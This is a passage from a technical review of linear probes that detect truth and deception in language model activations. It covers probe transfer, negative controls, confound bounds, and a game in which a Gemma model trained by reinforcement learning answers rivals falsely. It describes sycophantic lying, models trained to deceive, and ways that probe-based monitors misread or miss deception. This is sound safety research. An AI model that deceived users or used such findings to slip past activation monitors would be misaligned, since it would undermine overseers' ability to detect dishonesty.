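The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data. For example, suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.01 along another. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) rank statements almost identically, and their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.998. Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which wrongly suggests that they disagree.

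This is the measure that predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine, when Ying and colleagues compared each transferred probe with one trained on the target. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found an R² above 0.93 in three models, at several layers and for concepts other than truth. They also proved why. If s is the gap between the transferred probe's class means on the target, in standard deviations of its scores, then for balanced classes with bell-shaped scores

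AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²),

provided that the target's own probe is close to optimal and separates the classes well. With s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.45. The relationship is looser if the target's probe is a difference of means (R² of 0.79).

Given the proof, the R² of 0.98 does little to explain why a transfer fails. The Mahalanobis cosine and transfer performance both depend on s, so a low Mahalanobis cosine is another measurement of the failed transfer, and any of the four explanations could produce it. The Mahalanobis cosine also can't predict transfer to an unlabelled dataset, because computing it requires a probe trained on that dataset's labels. It is useful here mainly because it shows that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence for separate truth directions.

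### Five types of truth and two types of lying

Ying and colleagues propose that directions of every degree of generality coexist in a model, from one that works everywhere to others that work in a single domain. Their main tests used Llama-3.3-70B and these datasets, along with three existing sets of deceptive answers:

| Dataset | Example or procedure |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
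| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | The model calls a described action wrong or not wrong |
| Sycophantic lying | The model abandons its original answer to a science question after a user with expert credentials prefers another |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie |

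Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any one of the five types of truth transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. Transfer to sycophantic lying and expectation-inverted lying was poor, with an AUROC of about 0.55 for both. The jointly trained probe roughly matched the best individual probe on every dataset.

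Some of the success among the five types may come from wording. The language model Gemini wrote the true claims for four of them and then altered each claim to make it false, sometimes by adding "not". A probe that associates "not" with falsehood would therefore score higher on all four. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated data may contain such features. The transfer to ethical judgements is harder to explain this way, because "This is not wrong" is often the right answer there. Wording-only baselines for these transfers, like those in *How High Is 0.6?*, would show how much the wording contributes.

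Transfer to expectation-inverted lying seems to fail mostly because the labels there depend on what the user expects. A perfect probe for truth about the world would have an AUROC of 0 on them. In the four generated datasets, the user asks for a fact, so true statements are also the expected ones, and a probe can learn either property. A score of 0.55 suggests a mixture of the two. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types, as it would if it relied partly on truth with the sign reversed.

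The probe trained on everything has to score a true statement as honest when the user wants facts and as a lie when the user wants falsehoods, so its direction can't simply represent whether a statement is true.

Ying and colleagues then used erasure to look for more general and more specific directions. They applied INLP to all the datasets together and found five mutually perpendicular directions that each worked across the datasets. The first had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on deception about insider trading. After removing these and other directions shared by some of the datasets, they still found directions that worked well on one dataset and were near chance on most others. Erasing a single type of truth with LEACE also damaged transfer between some of the remaining datasets but not others. In a model fitted to all these results, most of the capacity was in directions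 shared by three to six datasets.

A direction that predicts the label in only one dataset may just be tracking a confound in that dataset. Steering gives some evidence that the specific directions do more than this. Ying and colleagues added each direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the odds of the right answer to a factual question against a wrong answer of the same kind. On average, the specific directions multiplied these odds by about 1.05 and the general direction by about 0.93 (reported as changes in log-probability of +0.05 and −0.07). The effects are small, and they were smallest on questions where the model had favoured the wrong answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did harm because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm.

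Further training can also change how well a probe transfers. In the base versions of the 8B and 70B Llama models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants, probes trained on four of the types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 70B. Alignment fell similarly in the Qwen models, but only when the probes used stronger regularization. Anyone reusing a probe after a model update should test it again, even on data it handled before.

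### One general direction or a sum of specific ones

A jointly trained probe may simply add up task-specific directions. If seven tasks have perpendicular directions, the sum of those directions works on all seven, although each task's signal becomes weaker by a factor of √7. Accuracy barely drops if the signals are strong enough.

The table compares this case with one where the tasks' truth directions share half their squared length. The class means are 8 standard deviations apart in the first case and 4 in the second, and noise is equal in every direction.

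| Truth directions | Probe trained on the task alone | Sum over all seven tasks | Sum over the other six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Half shared | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The two rows of the table differ only in the last column, so we can test between them by leaving the target task out of joint training. When Azizian and colleagues did this, performance dropped substantially on every task. A more flexible classifier with 16 small neural networks did no better. When they included every task, the joint probe did about as well as a sum of the separate probes. They take this as further evidence that the directions are perpendicular, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere when added. But a component that several probes share with the same sign adds up instead of cancelling, so the sum's performance fits both rows.

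The evidence suggests that probes for different types of truth detect partly the same thing. Probes trained on one of the five types transfer to the others without joint training, so they must share something, whether truth or a common confound. But detecting sycophantic lying seems to require examples of it in training, as we would expect if a general direction were a sum of specific ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be such sums. By their definition, a sum still counts as a general truth direction because it separates true from false in every dataset, so part of their disagreement with Azizian and colleagues is about terminology. The two papers agree more in practice than their titles suggest, since neither result gives much reason to trust a probe on a kind of deception missing from its training data.

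A stricter cut-off can partly make up for the missing data, but it rejects many correct answers. Azizian and colleagues tried to accept fewer than 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average. The most cautious method accepted 9% of wrong answers, but only 24% of correct ones.

### Probes trained and tested on altered text

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tests whether a model still represents truth when the text looks unfamiliar. It alters statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order ("Yoda speak"), negation, and translation into French and Spanish. Because it trains a new probe on each altered version, its results can't be due to a learned direction failing to transfer.

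On the original True-False statements of Azaria and Mitchell, Llama-3.1-8B's linear and neural-network probes and its own true-or-false judgements all had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The paper then related AUROC to perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text's tokens are to the model. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes and −0.64 for the model's judgements. For the neural-network probe, they varied widely between models and datasets:

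| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

The paper calls these slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope can't go below −1 when there is only one predictor. The slopes are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for measuring how much AUROC was lost. The paper concludes that truth representations degrade regardless of the model, but none of Gemma-3-4B's slopes is more than about one standard error from zero.

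Restricting MMLU to questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly raised the AUROC but didn't make it decline less steeply. For the neural-network probe, the slope was −0.67 on this subset and −0.53 on all questions. For the model's own judgements, it was −0.67 and −0.59. The paper infers that a model can answer a question correctly and still have a fragile representation of the answer. But the model answered the original questions correctly, and it might get the altered versions wrong.

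Lost information can't easily explain the whole decline in AUROC. Some alterations do remove information, such as when a typo in an atomic number makes a true statement false while its label stays the same. But changing the word order keeps the information, and AUROC still fell as perplexity rose. Translation also lowered AUROC, without measurably raising perplexity, even though a good translation should lose little information. In *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), six models averaged 71.3 for truthfulness on a machine-translated Spanish TruthfulQA and 72.2 on a human translation.

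The method could explain some of the remaining decline. The paper used the original statements to choose each probe's layer and kept that layer for the altered ones, although a model may need more layers to make sense of garbled text. The probes also read only the final token, and unusual word order changes which word comes last. Neither problem affects the model's own true-or-false judgements, which also got worse, so the decline isn't only an artefact of probing.

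Natural rewording may do less damage. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered the benchmark accuracy of even the largest models it tested by several points, while paraphrases were comparatively harmless. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* didn't test natural paraphrases, which its authors considered hard to generate reliably. Its results are good evidence that truth becomes harder to read from one layer and token when text looks odd, but weaker evidence that the knowledge itself is brittle. Asking the model to restore each altered statement before judging it would help separate these two explanations.

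### Choosing between the explanations

The table assumes that a transferred probe has already failed.

| Check | Outcome | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Train a wording-only classifier on the source and test it on the target | It is far below chance, like the probe | The probe probably learned a confound that reverses in the target |
| | It is near chance | Simple wording doesn't explain a reversal, but a confound such as close association still could |
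| Retrain the probe on the target | It clearly beats the target's wording-only baseline | The activations contain usable information about the label, so the original direction was wrong or incomplete |
| | It only matches that baseline | The new probe may be reading the wording, so its success doesn't show that the model represents truth |
| | It fails, but people can judge the text | The model may not represent truth here; try other layers, tokens and prompts, and check whether the model answers correctly |
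| | It fails, and people can't judge the text either | The data have lost information, or the labels are wrong |
| Train jointly on several other datasets, without the target | It works on the target | The datasets share a direction that the original source didn't isolate, though they may also share a confound |
| Add the target to the joint training | It works only now | The target needs its own direction or has its own confound; compare with its wording-only baseline |
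| | It still fails, although a probe trained on the target alone works | One linear direction can't serve all the datasets, so use separate probes |

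## Negative controls and allowance for unmeasured confounds

A probe that transfers well may still rely on a confound that every test dataset shares. A negative control checks for such a confound by testing the probe on a task where truth can't improve its accuracy. If the probe still beats chance, something other than truth must be responsible.

According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. They borrowed the idea from laboratory scientists, who repeat an experiment with a key ingredient left out. The classic example is flu vaccination. Vaccinated people fall ill less often, but healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated, so researchers also look at outcomes the vaccine can't prevent, such as injuries. If vaccinated people have fewer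 injuries too, they probably differ from unvaccinated people in other ways, and those differences may explain part of the vaccine's apparent protection against flu.

Injury is a negative control outcome here. A negative control exposure replaces the suspected cause instead of the outcome. For example, someone studying whether a mother's smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight can check whether the father's smoking appears to lower it too.

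A valid negative control must have no causal link to the variable it is tested against, and it must share the suspected confounding. Injury meets both conditions in a vaccine study, because the vaccine doesn't affect injuries, while frailty affects both vaccination and injury. Eye colour meets only the first condition, because frailty doesn't affect it. Finding no association between vaccination and eye colour therefore wouldn't rule out confounding by frailty. Researchers often neglect the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the confounding.

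For a probe, a researcher can replace the test statements, the training labels or the activations:

| Test | Procedure | Result expected of a truth probe | Meaning of a different result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant truth | Score only true statements, in two styles | AUROC of 0.5 between the styles | The score responds to style |
| Invented entities | Score statements about things that don't exist, in two styles | AUROC of 0.5 between the styles | The score responds to style even without any fact to judge |
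| Arbitrary labels | Train the same kind of probe on random labels | Close to 0.5 on held-out statements | The probe has memorised items that appear on both sides of the split |
| Likely text | Train on likely and unlikely text that states no facts, then test on truth | Close to 0.5 | Likelihood could explain part of a truth probe's score on that dataset |
| Another model | Train the same kind of probe on a second model's activations | A lower score, if the label describes the first model | The label is predictable without access to the first model |

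### Holding truth constant

Suppose a researcher writes 300 true statements, each in a plain and a hedged version, scores them with a trained probe, and finds that plain statements outscore hedged ones with an AUROC of 0.80. All the statements are true, so the probe must be responding to the hedging or to something that comes with it. An AUROC of 0.20 would be just as bad, because it is equally far from 0.5.

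If the scores have bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.80 means that the average scores of the two styles are 1.19 standard deviations apart. If the same probe separates true from false statements within each style with an AUROC of 0.90, their averages are 1.81 standard deviations apart, so hedging moves the score about two-thirds as far as truth does. On a dataset where every true statement is plain and every false one is hedged, the two effects add up and the AUROC is 0.98. If every true statement is hedged and every false one is plain, the AUROC is 0.67.

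This control can detect a confound that a held-out test misses. In the two-variable model with r = 0.6, |b| = 2|a| and noise of standard deviation |a|, the difference-of-means probe has an AUROC of about 0.9 on held-out statements. Among true statements, it separates the two styles with an AUROC of 0.985, but its AUROC for truth within one style is only 0.82.

The hedge must not change what the statement claims. "Paris is probably in France" is a weaker claim than "Paris is in France", and a probe might reasonably score it lower. Length and formality are easier to vary without changing the claim.

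Differences in scores between topics are harder to interpret, because a model may know more about some topics than others. Suppose true statements average a score of 2 on cities and 1 on medicines. If false statements average −2 on cities and −1 on medicines, the scores for medicines are closer to zero for both true and false statements, as we would expect if the model is less sure about medicines. If false statements about medicines average −3 instead, medicines score one point lower than cities whether the statements are true or false, which suggests that the probe responds to the topic itself. The researcher should therefore repeat the test among false statements.

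Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result. A researcher might require the whole 95% interval to lie between 0.45 and 0.55. If the statements in the two styles are independent, this takes about 260 statements in each style when the estimate is exactly 0.5, and more otherwise. With 30 in each style, the interval would extend about 0.15 on either side of the estimate, so a "null" result would mean very little.

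A null result can also come from two biases that cancel. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn about this in medical studies in *Negative controls*. For instance, if the hedged versions are longer, a probe that favours long statements but penalises hedges may score them about the same as the originals. A useful safeguard is to train a second probe on data with a planted confound and check that the control detects it.

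No fact settles which country an invented city is in, so a truth probe should score long and short versions of "The city of Norminsk is in France" about the same. Negation is a poor choice of style to vary here, because "Norminsk is not in France" is arguably true if Norminsk doesn't exist. The researcher should also assign countries at random, since a model may associate a name like Norminsk more strongly with Russia than with France.

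The average score of statements about invented places is harder to interpret than the difference between styles. A low average can't distinguish a probe that detects recall, the alternative to truth that Cheang and colleagues propose, from a probe trained to separate true statements from everything else, because both would give these statements low scores.

### Training on arbitrary labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorisation. Their probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising which word has which tag. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy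 on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is no better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, did not reliably help.

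For truthfulness, the researcher can give each city a random label, use that label for every training statement about the city, and test the probe on other statements about the same cities. A high score means the probe can recognise cities it has seen, so its score on the real labels may partly come from memorised facts. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can't beat chance on the random labels of unseen words. The same is true of unseen cities, so comparing the two scores adds little if the training and test sets already contain different cities.

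*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This small gap made the probe look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that a representation can contain the information needed to predict labels even when those labels are random. In Hewitt and Liang's task, for instance, a representation that clearly identifies each word makes any labelling of words easier to learn.

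High selectivity does not rule out a confound. A probe that detects only answer length would be highly selective on a dataset where length predicts the label. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore over-interprets high selectivity when it takes it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

Shuffling the labels across the whole dataset shows what scores luck can produce, which is useful when a researcher has tried many layers. It cannot show whether a probe depends on truth or style, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and both. A probe that depends entirely on style will drop to chance after shuffling, just as a perfect truth probe would.

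The remedy is to shuffle labels only among statements of the same style, which preserves the link between style and label. In the two-variable example, with large samples, the scores are as follows:

| Training and test labels | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.90 |
| Shuffled within each style | 0.80 |
| Shuffled across the whole dataset | 0.50 |

The shuffle within styles shows that style alone can account for 0.30 of the probe's 0.40 lead over chance, although the ordinary shuffle suggests that the whole lead is meaningful.

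*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this method for a different kind of probe, which predicted whether hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into the model. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so position was a confound. All 50 real probes beat controls whose labels were shuffled only among states at the same position, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5-7B.

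This method works only if the researcher knows the confound and has labelled it. If style perfectly predicts truth, all statements in a given style have the same label, so shuffling labels within styles changes nothing.

### Likely text and inserted features

Marks and Tegmark built a control for likelihood. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending with either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token. They then trained probes to separate the two kinds of passage and tested the probes on true and false statements.

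The likelihood probes did poorly on average. They were accurate on some datasets, such as the Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood almost always match, and worse than chance on others where they tend not to. A good score on the translations alone is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth, since a likelihood probe also scores well on them.

Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to Llama 2's activations while the model judged translations as true or false. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model judges false statements to be true as confidently as it normally does true ones. In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction from likely text, which was trained without any facts, scored 0.70. That was lower than the 0.85 for the direction from plain and negated city statements, but much higher than the 0.26 for the one from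 "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Successful steering on this dataset therefore doesn't establish that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the close link between truth and likelihood in the translations may explain why the likely-text direction had such a large effect.

The control also may not fully share the confounding. Its unlikely passages often end in a word that makes no sense, as in "I have installed python 3.7 together", while a false statement like "The city of Paris is in Japan" is grammatical. A probe trained on the control could learn to detect broken text and be of no use on such statements. The reverse test is also worth adding, in which a finished truth probe is scored on fluent text that varies in likelihood but states no facts.

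Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, inserted an irrelevant feature on purpose. They were testing probes trained without labels, mainly contrast-consistent search, the method introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It takes each question with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and with the answer "No" (x⁻), and looks for a probe p that minimises

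[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. A probe that tracks truth can meet both conditions, but so can a probe that tracks something else. Farquhar and colleagues prove that for any yes-or-no property h of the question, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss.

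In the first experiment, each prompt asked whether a film review was positive and had the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. Two simpler methods, based on clustering and on the direction of greatest variation, mostly detected the inserted word. Contrast-consistent search varied with its random starting point, and in many runs identified the word with 100% accuracy. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

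In a subtler version, the prompt only described Alice as someone who always gives wrong answers about companies. On texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent search probes matched Alice's answer, while the simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all these experiments. The two-variable model predicts this because the inserted word had no correlation with the label. Labels protect a probe from a prominent feature only if that feature is not correlated with truth in the training data.

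### Another model's activations

A probe for whether a model will answer correctly may only detect how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by training probes on one model's activations, taken from the question alone, to predict another model's correctness. If a second model's activations predict the first model's errors as well as the first model's own activations do, the probe gives no evidence that the first model has private information about its own success.

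When all questions were included, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's activations in predicting whether the first model answered correctly. On TriviaQA, the difference in AUROC between a model's own probe and the best probe on another model ranged from −0.010 to 0.018 across four models. But the models usually succeed and fail on the same questions (about 80% of the time on factual ones), so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts success for the others.

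Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's own probe now had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA, but none on the mathematics dataset MATH. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because one model is right whenever the other is wrong, so a probe could learn to reverse the other model's signal.

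The small advantage on factual questions suggests that models have some private information, but probably overstates how much. On these questions, any sign of the second model's own success makes the probe trained on that model perform worse, so the gap reflects both models' private information.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, found a similarly small benefit when predicting whether a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Monitors with access to the original computations beat the best monitors trained on altered versions of the same conversation by at most 0.014 AUROC.

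When the target is truth about the world, probes trained on either of two capable models should work, because both models encode facts such as Paris being in France. A good result with a second model therefore doesn't count against the first probe. A weak model is a better control for this target, since it can represent style but encodes few facts. Azaria and Mitchell's comparison with BERT, which stayed near chance on held-out topics, was close to such a control.

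### How strong an unmeasured confound would have to be

Negative controls test only the confounds that someone has thought of. For other confounds, a researcher can ask how strong an unknown one would have to be to explain the result. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this approach for smoking and lung cancer in 1959. If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, a hidden factor that fully explains the difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

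There is a similar limit for AUROC. Suppose a binary confound is present in a share t of true statements and a share f of false ones, and a probe detects nothing else. A true statement outscores a false one when only the true one has the confound, and they tie when both or neither have it. Counting ties as half,

AUROC = t(1 − f) + ½[t·f + (1 − t)(1 − f)] = (1 + t − f)/2.

If half the statements are true, the AUROC of a single binary confound equals q, the share of statements on which it agrees with the label. So such a confound can fully explain a probe's AUROC of 0.95 only if it agrees with the label on at least 95% of the statements.

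Some datasets have that much agreement built in, though it may seem hard to miss. In plain city statements, whether the city and country are closely associated matches whether the statement is true almost every time. The limit rules out weak confounds, but a confound that comes from how the false statements were made can easily exceed it.

Testing a particular confound with truth held constant gives a tighter limit. If the probe separates the two styles with an AUROC of A, style alone produces an AUROC of 0.5 + (2q − 1)(A − 0.5) for truth, which is only 0.68 when A and q are both 0.80.

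Known confounds can also explain part of a score. If the known and unknown confounds are independent within each class and have bell-shaped distributions, their squared separations add up. The unknown one must then have an AUROC of

Φ(√(z² − k²)),

where z and k are the values of Φ⁻¹ for the AUROCs of the probe and of the known confounds. On TruthfulQA, Aiersilan's probes had an AUROC of about 0.91 and the six text features had 0.715. An unknown confound would need an AUROC of about 0.89 on its own to explain the rest, far more than the six features achieve together. (The probes and the text classifier were tested on different items, so this is a rough figure.)

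Successful transfer is even harder to explain by a confound, which must correlate with truth in the same direction in both datasets, or the probe inverts. The confound's agreement with truth in the new dataset also limits the probe's accuracy there. Marks and Tegmark's probe, trained on number comparisons, reached 97% accuracy on Spanish translations. To explain this, a single binary confound would have to agree with truth on 97% of the translations. It would also have to correlate with truth across "larger than" and "smaller than" statements combined, which rules out the order of the numbers. A property such as being commonly believed remains possible, because it correlates with truth in nearly every dataset.

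Several weak confounds can together exceed the limit, because a linear probe can add them up. The table covers confounds that are independent within each class and that the probe weights equally.

| Agreement of each confound with the label | Confounds needed for an AUROC of 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1 |
| 90% | 2 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 70% | 8 |
| 60% | About 34 |

Eight features that each agree with truth 70% of the time would be easy to overlook. Real confounds usually overlap, so it would take more than eight to reach the same AUROC of 0.95, but an activation with 4,096 numbers can easily encode that many. Testing the probe on a new dataset also gives some protection. If two of the eight features reverse their correlation with truth in the new dataset and the others stay the same, the AUROC drops to about 0.80.

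Epidemiologists can allow for many small biases without identifying each one. As Bots and colleagues explain, Schuemie and colleagues run an analysis on dozens of negative controls (37 and 67 in their original examples) and use the spread of the results as the null distribution, instead of assuming zero effect. For a probe, the controls could be 40 contrasts unrelated to truth, such as long versus short or formal versus casual, each using only true statements.

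Suppose the gaps between the two sides of these 40 contrasts average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5, with each gap measured in standard deviations of the probe's score. On a new dataset, the probe separates true from false with an AUROC of 0.71, a gap of about 0.8. With a thousand statements, this would be overwhelming evidence by an ordinary test. But the gap is only 1.6 times the standard deviation across the contrasts, which gives a p-value of about 0.11, so a style difference could plausibly have produced it. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of 2.3 and would still stand out. The calculation assumes that the biases are normally distributed and that the 40 contrasts are typical of the differences between true and false statements in the new dataset, which may not hold if the false statements were made by an unusual method.

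## Tests in which truth and a confound disagree

Even when a probe transfers clearly better, we may not know what it detects. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained probes for deception and sycophancy using only the three directions along which a model's activations vary most when it plays different characters, such as a whistleblower or a spin doctor. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations. The restriction may have removed cues peculiar to one dataset. It may also have kept a cue that all the datasets share, such as an evasive tone. We would expect either to improve transfer.

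In a conflict test, every true statement has the style that went with falsehood in training, and every false statement has the style that went with truth. A probe that tracks truth will still score the true statements higher, while a probe that tracks style will score the false ones higher.

Most probes respond to both, so it helps to compare the conflict test with an ordinary test in which truth and style agree. Suppose truth moves the score by T standard deviations and style moves it by S. The gap between true and false statements is T + S in the ordinary test and T − S in the conflict test. If scores have bell-shaped distributions, each gap equals √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC), so the two results are enough to find T and S:

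| AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, conflict test | T (truth) | S (style) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.34 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.53 |

The probe in the second row beats chance on both tests, but style still moves its score almost three-quarters as far as truth does. The probe in the third row usually scores false statements above true ones on the conflict test, but its AUROC would be about 0.71 if style were held fixed. A conflict test alone therefore shows only which influence is larger. The calculation assumes that style is equally strong in both tests, so the two sets of statements should otherwise differ as little as possible.

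### True statements that are unlikely text

Text probability is a natural confound to test, because true statements are usually more probable than false ones. In Marks and Tegmark's negated datasets, true statements tend to be less probable. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, Llama-2-70B assigns the highest probability of any country to "France", which would make the sentence false. The correlation between truth and text probability is −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated Spanish translations. If text probability has a bell-shaped distribution within each class, a probe that detected only text probability would have an AUROC of about 0.13 on the negated cities and less than 0.01 on the negated translations.

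Many truth probes still work on these statements. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, for example, probes trained on plain and negated cities transferred well to negated translations. Much of this success is due to their training data, in which truth and text probability correlate at 0.85 for the plain city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones, averaging about 0.11. The result is good evidence that mixing statements with their negations keeps a probe from tracking text probability, but much weaker evidence about probes trained only on plain statements.

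In a negated dataset, truth also disagrees with how closely the city and country are associated, so a probe whose predictions are inverted there could be detecting either that association or likelihood. Common belief still agrees with truth in this dataset, so a probe that detects common belief would pass the test.

von Klinski and colleagues changed the likelihood of an answer without changing the answer. Their prompts contain a game of many rounds in which the model answers simple questions, such as whether 7 is a prime number, and earns a point for each false answer. Nearly all the earlier answers in the prompt are false, so the model expects another false one. In all 100 test questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. Of nine probes based on earlier work, three had an AUROC of 0.98 or more on this test, and the other six ranged from 0.40 to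 0.79.

The high scores may slightly overstate how well probes detect truth. In each round, the prompt also gives a "factual assessment" of the question, such as "Yes", so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the answer matches a word in the prompt.

### Two labels that agree on every training example

In the negated datasets, the confound is imperfectly correlated with truth, and training data can include exceptions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026) examines the extreme case in which the training data contain no exceptions, which it calls perfect aliasing.

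In the paper's game, the system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 in every trial.

| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
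| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose one researcher trains a probe for the secret bit on ally trials only, and another trains a probe for the required answer on the same trials. The activations and labels are the same, so both get exactly the same probe. They cannot determine from the training data which of the two properties it detects.

On rival trials, the secret bit and the required answer are opposite labels. AUROC is the fraction of pairs of trials, one from each class, that the probe orders correctly, with ties counted as half. Swapping the labels makes every correctly ordered pair wrong and every wrongly ordered pair correct, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1, whatever the model has learned.

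The main experiment used a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reinforcement learning to play the game, and it answered every rival falsely. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials, across three separately trained models. This is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 for the secret bit in all three models, so the activations still contained it. Seen alone, the 0.006 could easily be misread as evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

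The comparison isn't quite fair, because the mixed probe had about 700 training trials and the ally-only probe had about 350. The paper includes no comparison with equal numbers, so it doesn't attribute the whole gain to separating the labels. More ally trials probably wouldn't have helped much, since the two labels would agree on all of those too. The mixed probe also needs rival trials with known answers, which someone monitoring a deceptive model may not have.

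Aliased training doesn't always produce an inverted probe. Two other models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the secret bit, and their ally-only probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. The result also depends on the layer. In one of the Gemma models, the ally-only probe was perfect at some earlier layers, but its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and to 0 by layer 29 (of 42). The two-variable model of truth and style suggests why. With perfect aliasing, the gap on rival trials is proportional to |a|² − |b|², so its sign depends on whether the secret bit or the required answer moves the activation further. The required answer presumably moves it further in late layers, which prepare the model's output.

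A more serious limitation is that the prompt contains the secret bit. The mixed probe was perfect from layer 4 on, so it could be detecting a stored copy of a word in the prompt. The paper therefore includes a version in which the model has to work out the bit. For example, the prompt might give the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21 items, and define the bit as 1 if the first queue is shorter. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and was perfect by layer 24, so it wasn't just detecting a copied word. The ally-only probe also fell below chance, but only to 0.374, in a run where the model lied to rivals about half the time. Three attempts to train a model that both works out the bit and reliably lies about it failed.

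### Measuring partial aliasing

Perfect aliasing is most likely in artificial settings, but partial aliasing is common. When a deception probe's label is the instruction to be honest or deceptive, that label agrees with actual lying only as far as the model obeys. Suppose the model lies in a share h of its answers when told to be honest and a share d when told to deceive. With equal numbers of both instructions, the two labels agree in a share

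γ = ½[(1 − h) + d]

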